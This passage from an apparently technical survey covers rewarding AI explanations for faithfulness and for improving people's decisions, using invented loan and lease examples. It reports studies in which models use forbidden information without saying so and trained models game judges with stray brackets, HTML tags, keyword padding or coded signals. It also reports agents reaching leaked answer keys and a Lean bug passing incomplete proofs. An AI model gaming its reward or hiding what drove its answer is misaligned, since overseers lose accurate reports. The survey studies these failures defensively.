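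The rule is meant to discourage discrimination, which a lender could otherwise hide behind a harmless reason, and to help applicants improve or correct their applications. The income explanation defeats both purposes. An applicant who spends a year raising her income would be flagged again if she still lived in the same postcode. The American consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation, but according to Shanklin and colleagues the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

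Even people who agree that an explanation should be faithful may disagree about which one is. Shanklin and colleagues show that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. *Sufficiency* is how far the model's score falls when it sees only the features that the explanation names, so a small fall is good. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the score falls when those features are removed, so a large fall is good. In an invented example, a model uses postcode, income and debt, and gives an applicant a 90% probability of default:

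| Feature the explanation names | Probability with only this feature | Probability without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 60% | 85% | 30 points | 5 points |
| Income | 30% | 65% | 60 points | 25 points |

The postcode is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it comes closest to producing the score alone. Income is better by comprehensiveness, because low income and high debt together nearly produce the score without the postcode. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is wrong. "The model flagged her because of X" can mean that X was enough or that X was needed, and the right meaning depends on the explanation's purpose. Developers who add faithfulness to a reward therefore have to choose what the explanation should claim.

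### Training on text without checking its origin

In the ICLR 2026 conference paper *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested how an approval reward affects faithfulness. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. In a second task, the model had to complete a sentence with "he" or "she" while avoiding stereotypes about professions. A reward model ranked ten responses to each question, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer the highest-ranked response to the lowest.

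The reward model received only the question and the response. It gave correct solutions high scores if they didn't mention the book and lower scores if they disclosed using it, so the best strategy was to use the book without mentioning it. To counter this, Ferreira and colleagues had the model answer again with the solution or profession replaced. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response, shown only to the reward model, stating that the model had used the forbidden information.

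They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the forbidden information was there, and didn't say so. The table gives the results with the larger of two reward models, based on the majority of 16 responses:

| Training | Unfaithful, algebra | Unfaithful, pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 39.0% | 26.0% |
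| Admission added whenever the answer changed | 34.6% | 11.1% |
| Admission added only if the forbidden information had led to the correct or stereotypical answer | 34.3% | 15.2% |

Across both reward models and two ways of generating answers, ordinary training made explanations less faithful in six of eight comparisons. Adding admissions improved on ordinary training in 14 of 16. In algebra, though, most responses never admitted to using the book on any problem, under any of these methods. The fall from 39% to about 34% therefore happened because fewer answers depended on the book, and the explanations were no more open about using it.

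Algebra accuracy fell by at most about 5 points, and in some cases not at all. With single responses, for example, it was 82.3% after ordinary training and 77.6% with the more selective admissions. But the trained models were right only 54–60% of the time when the book didn't contain the solution, so some of the lost accuracy had come from copying.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. To find out whether the model used its written reasoning, they cut the text off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and recorded the probability $p_k$ that the model gave to its eventual answer. The *causal importance* of the reasoning is

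$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two probabilities are. If the model is already 95% sure of its answer before it starts to reason and stays that sure, the score is 0. If it gives the answer a 10% chance until halfway through and 95% from then on, the score is about 0.22 with natural logarithms.

They also measured *verifiability*. After removing the answer from the reasoning, they asked GPT-4o-mini to solve the puzzle twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question. If the two answers matched, the reasoning scored 1. This test is lenient because matching answers can both be wrong.

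During training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles and verifiability fell on 17. On puzzles where both ended up low, models trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 points better on average than models trained with it. Where either measure ended up high, reasoning added about 18 points.

### Explanations that fit either answer

Sometimes a lack of faithfulness also makes an explanation useless. Zhao and Daumé describe an explanation which says that a hotel review uses a lot of positive language, and which a model gave as a reason both for calling a review genuine and for calling one fake. To find such cases, they measure how far an explanation $e$ raises the model's own confidence in its prediction $a$ on question $q$:

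$$\log\frac{M(a\mid q,e)}{M(\neg a\mid q,e)}-\log\frac{M(a\mid q)}{M(\neg a\mid q)},$$

where $\neg a$ is the opposite prediction. If a model is 80% sure that a review is fake, but only 60% sure after reading its own explanation, the score is $\log 1.5-\log 4$, or about −1.0.

The score was negative for 62% to 86% of explanations, depending on which of three models wrote them. These figures may exaggerate the problem. Zhao and Daumé had fine-tuned the models to classify reviews without any analysis attached, so the unfamiliar format alone could have made the models less confident. A comparison with irrelevant text would have shown how much the format lowered their confidence.

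They then trained the models to prefer explanations with higher scores and tested the new explanations with Pruthi and colleagues' method, in which students see explanations only during their own training. Students predicted the models' outputs 1.5 to 9.7 points better with these explanations than with those the models gave before this training. However, consistency is only a minimum requirement for faithfulness. The claim about the applicant's falling income would score well because it strongly supports the bank model's flag, even though the postcode caused the flag.

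### Rewarding the disclosure of causes

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on a recipient's accuracy. They criticise MARIO, an earlier system that rewarded explanations for making another model more likely to answer correctly, because such a reward can favour persuasive text that hides the explained model's biases.

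Their own reward, also presented at ICLR 2026, is used in reinforcement learning with altered questions. In one example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and says he wanted to be helpful. The researchers change this to "secretly stayed late", and the model might then say that he wanted to take credit. The model scores 1 if its explanation mentions the added word when the word changed its answer, or leaves it out when it didn't, and 0 otherwise. The word changed the answer in half of the examples, so always mentioning it scores 0.5 on average.

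In one paper, two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on added words and, separately, on hints such as "my teacher believes the answer is A". The correlation between whether an addition affected the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66. If a model mentions the addition half the time, a correlation of 0.66 means that it does so correctly in about 83% of cases. The hint results need checking, because the paper reports the same two figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for models trained only to say whether a hint had changed their answer.

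The skill hardly transferred between added words and hints. One model trained on words reached 0.18 on hints, and the other showed no such effect. A model that has learned to disclose that it followed a teacher's opinion may therefore still fail to mention the effect of a postcode. The explanations also became shorter, which may leave overseers with less context. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how training changed the models' accuracy on the tasks themselves, so it is unknown whether the gain in faithfulness came with a loss of accuracy.

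Yu and colleagues measured accuracy when they added either causal importance or verifiability to the reward for a correct answer. When they weighted correctness and the added measure equally, that measure improved, the other generally improved too, and final accuracy stayed about the same. Verifiability still improved under a stricter check that removed restatements of the question from the reasoning.

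This is encouraging, but neither measure would reveal the postcode's influence. The postcode could lead a model to write that the applicant's income is too low, and that sentence could then determine the answer. The reasoning would be causally important and easy to follow, but it would not mention the postcode. The decoupled prover-verifier game requires even less, since its translator only has to preserve the solver's answer.

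### Testing readers on altered cases

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Counterfactual Simulation Training and OPeX already reward explanations that do this. In the loan example, the officer would have to predict whether the model would still flag the applicant if she lived elsewhere. If the explanation mentioned only her income, the officer would wrongly predict that it would.

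A combined reward could score both of the officer's answers:

$$r=\text{decision accuracy}+\lambda\times\text{prediction accuracy}.$$

Here are three invented explanations with $\lambda$ at 0.5:

| Explanation | Right about the loan | Right about the model after the postcode changes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her income has fallen by 40%." | 80% | 20% | 0.90 |
| "The model flagged her because of her postcode." | 60% | 90% | 1.05 |
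| "The model flagged her because of her postcode. Separately, her income has fallen by 40%." | 77% | 86% | 1.20 |

The third explanation separates the cause of the flag from the evidence about the applicant, so it serves both purposes. It lowers decision accuracy by 3 points in this example, because some officers, once they know where the flag came from, dismiss it and pay less attention to her income. It earns the highest reward for any $\lambda$ between about 0.05 and 4.25. Hiding the postcode earns the most below that range, and leaving out the income earns the most above it.

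None of the four training studies tested whether people decided more or less accurately with the more faithful explanations, so it is unknown how much accuracy would be lost in practice. If the loss is large, a bank could give officers the evidence about an applicant and auditors the cause of the model's flag, and train each text on its own reward. Officers would still need to know that the evidence doesn't explain the flag, or they would misinterpret the absence of a flag on the next applicant.

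Tests on altered cases also cover only the factors that someone thinks to alter. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read a sample of cases and suggest factors to test, which revealed effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that earlier manual studies had not covered. Their method tests one factor at a time, so it could miss a model that reacts only to a particular combination of postcode and occupation.

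## How a decision-accuracy reward can be gamed

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers want explanations that help anyone decide accurately about any question, but they can score only the decisions of particular recipients about particular questions. Anything that stays the same throughout training, such as a student model, simulator, group of people or set of questions, has quirks that can raise the score without making the explanations more useful. The explainer doesn't have to intend this, because a phrase that happens to exploit a quirk earns a higher reward, and training then makes it more common.

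### How the true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed more preference labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons, then trained a language model to maximize the score from one of the smaller models. That score, the *proxy*, kept rising during training, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell.

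If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one, the true score under reinforcement learning was close to

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the true score improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly further training erodes the gain. The peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$, the curve looks like this:

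| Distance from the original model, $d$ | 1 | 2.7 | 5 | 7.4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score (original model = 0) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.5 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model would keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. In the earlier calculation for student models, where half of each improvement carried over to people, the true score grew more slowly than the proxy but never declined.

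Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores. These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now far out of date, and the "true" scores themselves came from a model. The researchers also warn that the curves might not hold for a model that could deliberately manipulate its reward. Removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites evidence of the same rise and fall in models trained directly on preferences.

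### Cues that only one model reads

Researchers have observed several ways of exploiting a fixed model. When Cetin and colleagues trained an explainer without their penalty, it copied out the solution, which a person would notice immediately. They say this copying exploits language models' tendency to repeat what they have just read.

Other cues would mean nothing to a person. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model on school mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge was given the problem, the correct answer and the model's response, and scored the response from 1 to 5. The scores rose sharply, but accuracy on test problems peaked early. The model had begun adding excessive brackets and HTML tags, which fooled the judge. Giving a judge the correct answer therefore doesn't protect the reward if the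 judge is easily fooled.

A decision-accuracy reward has one more safeguard, because the student model has to choose the right answer and not just give a high score. But an explainer that can already work out the answer could signal it to the student model by using brackets for "yes" and tags for "no". The student model would decide correctly, while a tenant would see only clutter. The highlighting system described earlier signalled answers through punctuation in much the same way.

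Cues can also be ordinary words. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote a model's instructions to raise a judge's scores. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the optimiser added a standard introduction full of them to every rationale. The introduction added no content, but the scores went up.

Held-out items are a poor defence against such cues, because the explainer can use the same brackets or keywords on any question. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs.

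### Places where the simulator is wrong

A human decision simulator can mispredict how people will respond to explanations unlike those it learned from. Shu and colleagues measured the accuracy of HD-RL's simulator on the original hints, not on hints from the explainer it was later used to train. Suppose people in the original data did better when hints quoted the post. The explainer might then quote more and more phrases, including irrelevant ones, and the simulator would keep predicting better decisions. This example is hypothetical. HD-RL's hints did beat the alternatives with real people, but that comparison can't show how much of the predicted improvement was real.

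Learned judges provide the closest experimental evidence. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics. The reward was a frozen judge's estimate, made without seeing the correct answer, of whether each solution was right. The table gives results on held-out problems for three of the 12 pairings, before and after 150 training steps:

| Judge | Trained model's parameters | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
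|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Average accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any pairing. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller one still made no detectable gain, so the judges can't explain its failure to improve, though they can explain its steep falls in accuracy. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones were fooled less (a correlation of −0.69). The trained models were very small by current standards and were not penalized for drifting from their starting point, so a well-built system would probably do better.

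Some of the exploited errors looked ordinary. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The trained model got every step right except the last, where it gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge still scored the solution 0.82 out of 1.

A simulator's errors can also spread from a few items to a whole category. Yue and Vance trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. One strict grader accepted only answers to which it gave more than a 98% chance of being right, and it gave slightly lower chances to answers about former states. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance of being right.

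The 750 training questions included twelve about former states that Llama 3.1 answered correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. On questions outside the training set, Llama then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had named correctly before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused. With a more lenient grader, refusals rose from 5% to 90% when the researchers changed only the twelve verdicts by hand.

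By analogy, if a simulator wrongly predicts that people ignore explanations of one kind of lease clause, a few items with that error could teach the explainer to handle the whole category badly. The experiment trained short answers rather than explanations, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### People with habits and memories

Human recipients also have exploitable habits, as Li and Yin showed by altering importance scores. If the target is the correct answer, exploiting a habit can raise accuracy, but the same habit will mislead people when the explainer is wrong. HD-RL's suggestive adjectives could mislead people in this way.

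People can also learn a code over repeated trials. Suppose an explainer gives three reasons whenever the lease allows a dog and four whenever it doesn't, and tenants see the right answer after each decision. A tenant might be 60% accurate for ten leases, then notice the pattern and get the next ten right. Her average would be 80%, but someone new to the task would still be 60% accurate.

HD-RL's participants could have learned such a code from the number of hints. They improved over trials, but ordinary practice would have the same effect, so the improvement isn't evidence that they learned a code. HD-RL's training could not reward a code that people learn gradually, because the frozen simulator scores each explanation independently of earlier ones. The danger is greater when developers collect new decisions from the same people in every round of training.

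### Patterns in the questions

If 70% of the leases in a dataset allow dogs, an explainer can get tenants to 70% accuracy by always arguing for "yes". In a city where only 30% of leases allow dogs, the same explainer would leave them 30% accurate. Held-out leases from the original dataset wouldn't reveal the problem because about 70% of them allow dogs too.

Using equal numbers of each answer removes that shortcut but leaves others. For one human-written post, the hint from HD-RL's explainer was to look for "highly specific autobiographical details", such as the writer's job at a local cinema. A short summary leaves out most such details, so the hint may work only because GPT-5.4 wrote the AI posts from summaries.

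The simplest way to exploit a fixed test set is to find the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes early runs in which AI agents with file access worked in folders that contained the results of earlier evaluations, and the answer key leaked. Developers can also overfit a test without noticing. In the same project, developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a subset of 15 code directories, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories.

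Held-out items catch memorisation. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance.

### What an approval reward would do instead

Wang's judges gave a form of approval reward, because solutions earned more when the judge found them more convincing, so the wrong total of 31 earned a high reward. Under a decision-accuracy reward, the explainer earns 0 if the recipient accepts that total. This prevents the most obvious way to game an approval reward, but only on questions with known answers.

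Developers may have correct answers for thousands of leases and none for questions about whether to move in with a partner. It is uncertain how far a penalty for misleading explanations of leases carries over to other subjects. Yue and Vance's results suggest that training carries over when it targets something recognisable, such as a kind of question or the form of an answer. Penalising invented statistics in explanations of leases might therefore reduce them elsewhere, but a penalty for misreading one clause probably wouldn't improve explanations of other subjects. An explainer could also learn to be careful only with the kinds of question that developers score, and remain as persuasive as before on the rest.

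The reward also doesn't measure harm outside the decision. Suppose the lease forbids dogs, and the explainer convinces the tenant of this by falsely claiming that her landlord has evicted three people over pets. She decides correctly and the explainer earns a reward of 1, but she now fears losing her home. An approval reward might work better if she gives the frightening explanation a low rating. Developers therefore need separate checks for false claims, intimidation and breaches of privacy, even when accuracy improves.

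### What each defence blocks

No single defence covers every route:

| Defence | What it can block | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on new student models | Cues that one model reads | Weaknesses that models share | Computing time |
| Testing on items from a new source | Memorised answers and quirks of the dataset | Cues that work on any item | More items with known answers |
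| Replacing the human participants regularly | Codes learned over many trials | Habits that most people share | Recruitment |
| Combining several judges or simulators | Errors peculiar to one of them | Errors they have in common | Computing time |
| Limiting drift from the starting model | Strange text that scores well | Errors on ordinary text | Possibly smaller real gains |
| Paraphrasing explanations before scoring | Codes in punctuation, layout or length | Misleading content | Changes of meaning |
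| Fresh trials with people | Gains that don't help people decide | Rare failures and harm outside the decision | Money and delay |

New student models are easy to make, but near-copies of the original are likely to share its quirks. When Roytburg and colleagues tried a wider range of readers, including reasoning models, the new readers' rankings of explanations correlated with the original weak reader's at 0.74 to 0.93. But nobody had optimized the explanations for the original reader, so agreement might be much lower after such training.

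Combining judges didn't help Yue and Vance much. When one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. The two models trained with a majority vote of five judges still refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. The five networks in HD-RL's simulator all read the same internal states from Qwen, so averaging their predictions can't restore information missing from those states.

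The evidence on limiting drift is mixed. In the experiment with brackets and tags, a KL penalty prevented the worst of the gaming. Gradient regularisation, which steers training away from points where a small change to the model's weights would change the reward sharply, did too, and gave better final accuracy. A weaker judge with gradient regularisation achieved the same result as a stronger judge without it. According to the paper, however, the method could cause gaming if the judge's errors lie at stable points. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty only acted like stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the original model. Yue and Vance used a KL penalty throughout, and their models still stopped naming former capitals. "I don't know" is ordinary text, so a limit on drift does little to discourage it.

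Paraphrasing should remove stray tags, and it could break a code based on the number of reasons if the paraphraser is free to merge or split them. It would not correct one wrong sum in a fluent argument. If it did, the developer would be scoring the paraphraser's work. To keep the scores meaningful, recipients in deployment should read paraphrased explanations too.

Fresh human decisions help most when developers also use them to refit the simulator, much as the prover-verifier game retrains its verifier on new tricks. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of training a new reward model on fresh labels in each of $k$ rounds. If the rounds cover the same total distance $d$, the final true score rises by

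$$\beta\,d\log k.$$

In the invented example, one long round to a distance of 7.4 leaves the true score at 0, while two rounds of 3.7 raise it to about 2.6. This assumes the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ hold in both rounds, which the researchers did not test. They expect the formula to fail if developers divide training into too many short rounds.

### Designing an audit with people

An audit should use new participants and new items, and withhold the right answers until the end so that participants can't learn a code in the explanations. Randomly assigning participants to four groups separates the possible causes of a gain in accuracy. One group sees only the case, another sees the case and the AI's answer, and the other two see both plus an explanation from either the original explainer or the trained one.

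The groups without explanations matter because people and items change between audits. Suppose people who see the trained explainer's text are 68% accurate in one audit and 72% accurate in the next, while people who see only the AI's answer improve from 60% to 66%. The benefit of the explanation has fallen from 8 points to 6, even though accuracy with it rose.

An audit needs four groups instead of two, so it costs roughly $780, about twice as much as the earlier comparison of two finished explainers. Five audits during a training run would cost about $3,900.

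A serious failure can still have little effect on overall accuracy. Yue and Vance's strict judges made models refuse about as many known answers overall as random rejections did (25.5 per 100 new questions against 26.6), but the refusals were concentrated in particular categories. Suppose leases with a clause about assistance dogs make up 2% of items, and training lowers people's accuracy on them from 65% to 30%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.7 points, which the audit would almost certainly not detect. If the developer tests those leases separately, about 28 independent decisions per group give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. It is hard to know which categories to test, so developers should include those where the explainer's wording changed most during training.

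Using an audit to choose between versions of an explainer can also inflate the chosen version's score. If a developer audits 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest accuracy, chance alone will make it look about 2.4 points better than it is. The chosen version therefore needs a final test with people and items that weren't used to choose it.

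## Where the correct answers come from

A decision-accuracy reward needs questions whose answers somebody already knows, but people need explanations most when they can't easily check an answer. This is less of a problem if answers are expensive rather than unknown. A tenant may not be able to afford a lawyer, but a developer can pay lawyers to read a thousand leases, train an explainer on them and hope it also helps with the tenant's lease. Nobody can do this for a question such as whether a research plan will work, because no expert could supply the answers.

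Researchers have mostly chosen questions whose correct answers are easy to get. Kirchner and colleagues used school mathematics, where a program checks the final answer, and they note that their prover-verifier training assumes correct answers are available. In Yang and colleagues' chess lessons, an engine picked the move that the advice had to recommend, and their mathematics problems came with an audited answer key. Shu and colleagues built their dataset from posts whose origin they knew. Someone who comes across a suspicious post online doesn't know its origin. Developers who want to train on harder questions have to get the correct answers some other way.

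### What wrong answers do to the reward

Any other source of answers will produce some wrong labels, and the harm they do depends on whether the errors are random. The figures in this part are illustrative calculations, not published results.

Suppose random errors flip 10% of yes/no labels. If readers' true accuracy is $a$, their measured accuracy is

$$0.9a+0.1(1-a)=0.1+0.8a.$$

An explanation that raises true accuracy from 60% to 70% then appears to raise it from 58% to 66%, a gain of 8 points instead of 10. Comparing the two earlier explainers, at 60% and 65%, would take about 2,350 independent decisions per explainer instead of 1,470. Random errors increase the number of decisions needed, but the better explanation still scores higher on average.

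Systematic labelling errors can reverse the ranking of explainers. Suppose that in 10% of leases the tenant has an assistance dog, which the law lets her keep, but the labellers followed the lease's ban on pets and always recorded that she can't. One explainer sets out the law, and 80% of its readers decide correctly about these leases. Another repeats the labellers' mistake, and only 20% of its readers decide correctly. Both groups are 70% accurate on all other leases. Overall, the first explainer's readers are 71% accurate and the second's are 65% accurate, but scoring them against the labels swaps these figures.

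| Explainer | True accuracy | Measured, 10% of labels flipped at random | Measured, all assistance-dog labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out the law | 71% | 66.8% | 65% |
| Repeats the labellers' mistake | 65% | 62.0% | 71% |

If the labellers make systematic errors, training would favour the explainer that leads recipients to repeat them. Collecting more decisions wouldn't correct this bias, and testing on held-out items from the same labellers would produce the same wrong ranking.

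### Planting mistakes

Developers who have some correct answers can alter them to make wrong ones. For example, they could take a correct summary of a lease and change "dogs allowed with the landlord's written consent" to "dogs allowed". A program can make thousands of such changes for almost nothing. The altered answers are useful for training explanations that expose errors, because an accurate AI makes few mistakes of its own.

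However, planted mistakes tend to be easier to spot than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed code for computer chips. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by other language models, but only 9 of 504 planted bugs in the same designs. This is probably because a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug is part of code that it generated to look right. False alarms were about equally common in both conditions, with the reviewers rejecting 22% and 21% of correct code.

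*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a wider gap in a system that checks answers a model has drawn from a database. Fixed-rule checks stopped every planted error of their kind, and checks by an AI judge stopped 70–90%. But the system stopped only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers, not much more than the third to two-fifths of right answers it also stopped.

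Making planted mistakes more realistic may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted errors included nearly all the mistakes the models naturally made in multiplication, yet training on them did not teach the models to correct their own work.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers become known with time. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model forecasts the probability of an event and receives the logarithmic score once the outcome is known. Developers could reward an explainer in the same way for the forecasts people make after reading its explanations.

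The main drawback is delay, since a dispute over a lease might take a year to reach court. *FutureWorld* (2026) shortens the wait by asking each evening about events due the next day. Over five days, it still discarded an average of 35.65% of its questions because it could not find the answers on schedule. If news about obscure events arrives later, the remaining questions will mostly be about well-reported events.

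The correct answers to questions about past events are available immediately. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained forecasting models on 100,000 historical questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, and gave them only news from before each prediction date. But Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that resolved questions may appear in a model's original training data, so the model could recall the outcome instead of predicting it.

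Outcomes are also noisy. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess may be correct and a well-supported forecast wrong. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and a fair explanation leads readers to say 70% while an exaggerated one leads them to say 90%. The fair explanation has the better average log score, −0.61 against −0.76. But in the 70% of cases where the event happens, the exaggerated one scores better, −0.11 against −0.36. Only adding questions reduces this noise, because more explanations of the same question would all share one outcome.

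Decisions can also determine which outcomes anyone sees. A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it approves the loan. An explainer would therefore lose no reward for leading loan officers to refuse applicants who would have repaid.

### Simulating the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate outcomes instead of waiting for them. A customer asks a chatbot about three products, decides whether to buy one and sees a simulated outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution she needed. She then rates the chatbot. Under ordinary RLHF, she would rate it before finding out, so the chatbot could earn a high rating by raising false hopes.

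During training, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters played both the customer and the simulator that produced the outcomes. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two 8-billion-parameter models, trained on ratings given either before or after the outcome:

| Training ratings | People's rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
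|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome (RLHF) | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the simulated outcome (RLHS) | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Ratings are out of 5, and regret is based on whether buyers chose to return the product. Utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, but they made much better decisions with the one trained on ratings given after the outcome.

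The method assumes that the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. One way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator's predictions may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't influence them to earn a better rating.

An independent outcome can still be wrong, though. In this shop, a table of product features determined whether a purchase was suitable, so the correct answer already existed. If a simulator of lease disputes shared the labellers' mistake about assistance dogs, the explainer would learn it too. Liang and colleagues also say that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not rate a chatbot lower for discouraging them from buying a suitable product.

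### Paying experts

Developers can ask a panel of experts when no program or event supplies the answer. HD-RL's training run had 1,130 items. If each item were a lease, and lawyers charged $150 an hour and spent 20 minutes on each one, three opinions per lease would cost about $170,000, nearly 90 times the estimated cost of the decisions behind HD-RL's simulator.

A panel corrects individual mistakes but not shared ones. If each of three lawyers is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. If half of each lawyer's mistakes come from a misreading that all three share, the majority is right only 94% of the time, and most of the remaining errors are systematic.

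AI judges are cheaper but can accept far too many wrong answers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) studied systems that translate competition problems into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. An automated judge accepted 97.5% of one system's translations of the test problems, while human reviewers accepted 62.7%. For another system, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%. Using an AI's own answers as labels would be even riskier on hard questions. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind report that only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were "meaningfully correct".

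### Checking formal proofs

If students read an explanation and judge whether a mathematical statement is true, a proof in the formal language Lean can supply the correct answer. Lean checks automatically whether the proof is valid, but Ospanov and colleagues estimate that writing a formal proof might take a person ten times as long as writing an ordinary one.

The typical error is to prove the wrong statement. Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement matches the intended problem. For example, Lean gives 2 − 3 as 0 when both are natural numbers, which can change what a statement means. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, flagged 4,833 possible faults in about 10,000 problems and mechanically proved that 398 of them were real. These counts include repeated copies of the same problems, so they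 are not an error rate.

Formal checking therefore still needs experts, who check the statement instead of the proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements, requires review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Its contributors have still had to correct 291 statements. The checking software can also have loopholes that a model will learn to exploit during training. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in Lean that let at least three incomplete proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 pass as complete.

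A valid formal proof also doesn't establish that the prose people read is correct. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof, and Aristotle, an automated prover, produced a Lean version that passed. The mathematicians noticed a gap in ChatGPT's draft only afterwards. Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked. If a developer had used the Lean result to label the written argument as correct, readers who spotted the gap and rejected it would have been marked wrong.

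### Getting verdicts from a debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a way to get verdicts without labels. A strong model proposes an answer and argues for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The baseline, called consultancy, has no critic.

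The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2. They had known answers, but the researchers used these only to evaluate the verdicts. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The last column shows how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict:

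| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
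| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

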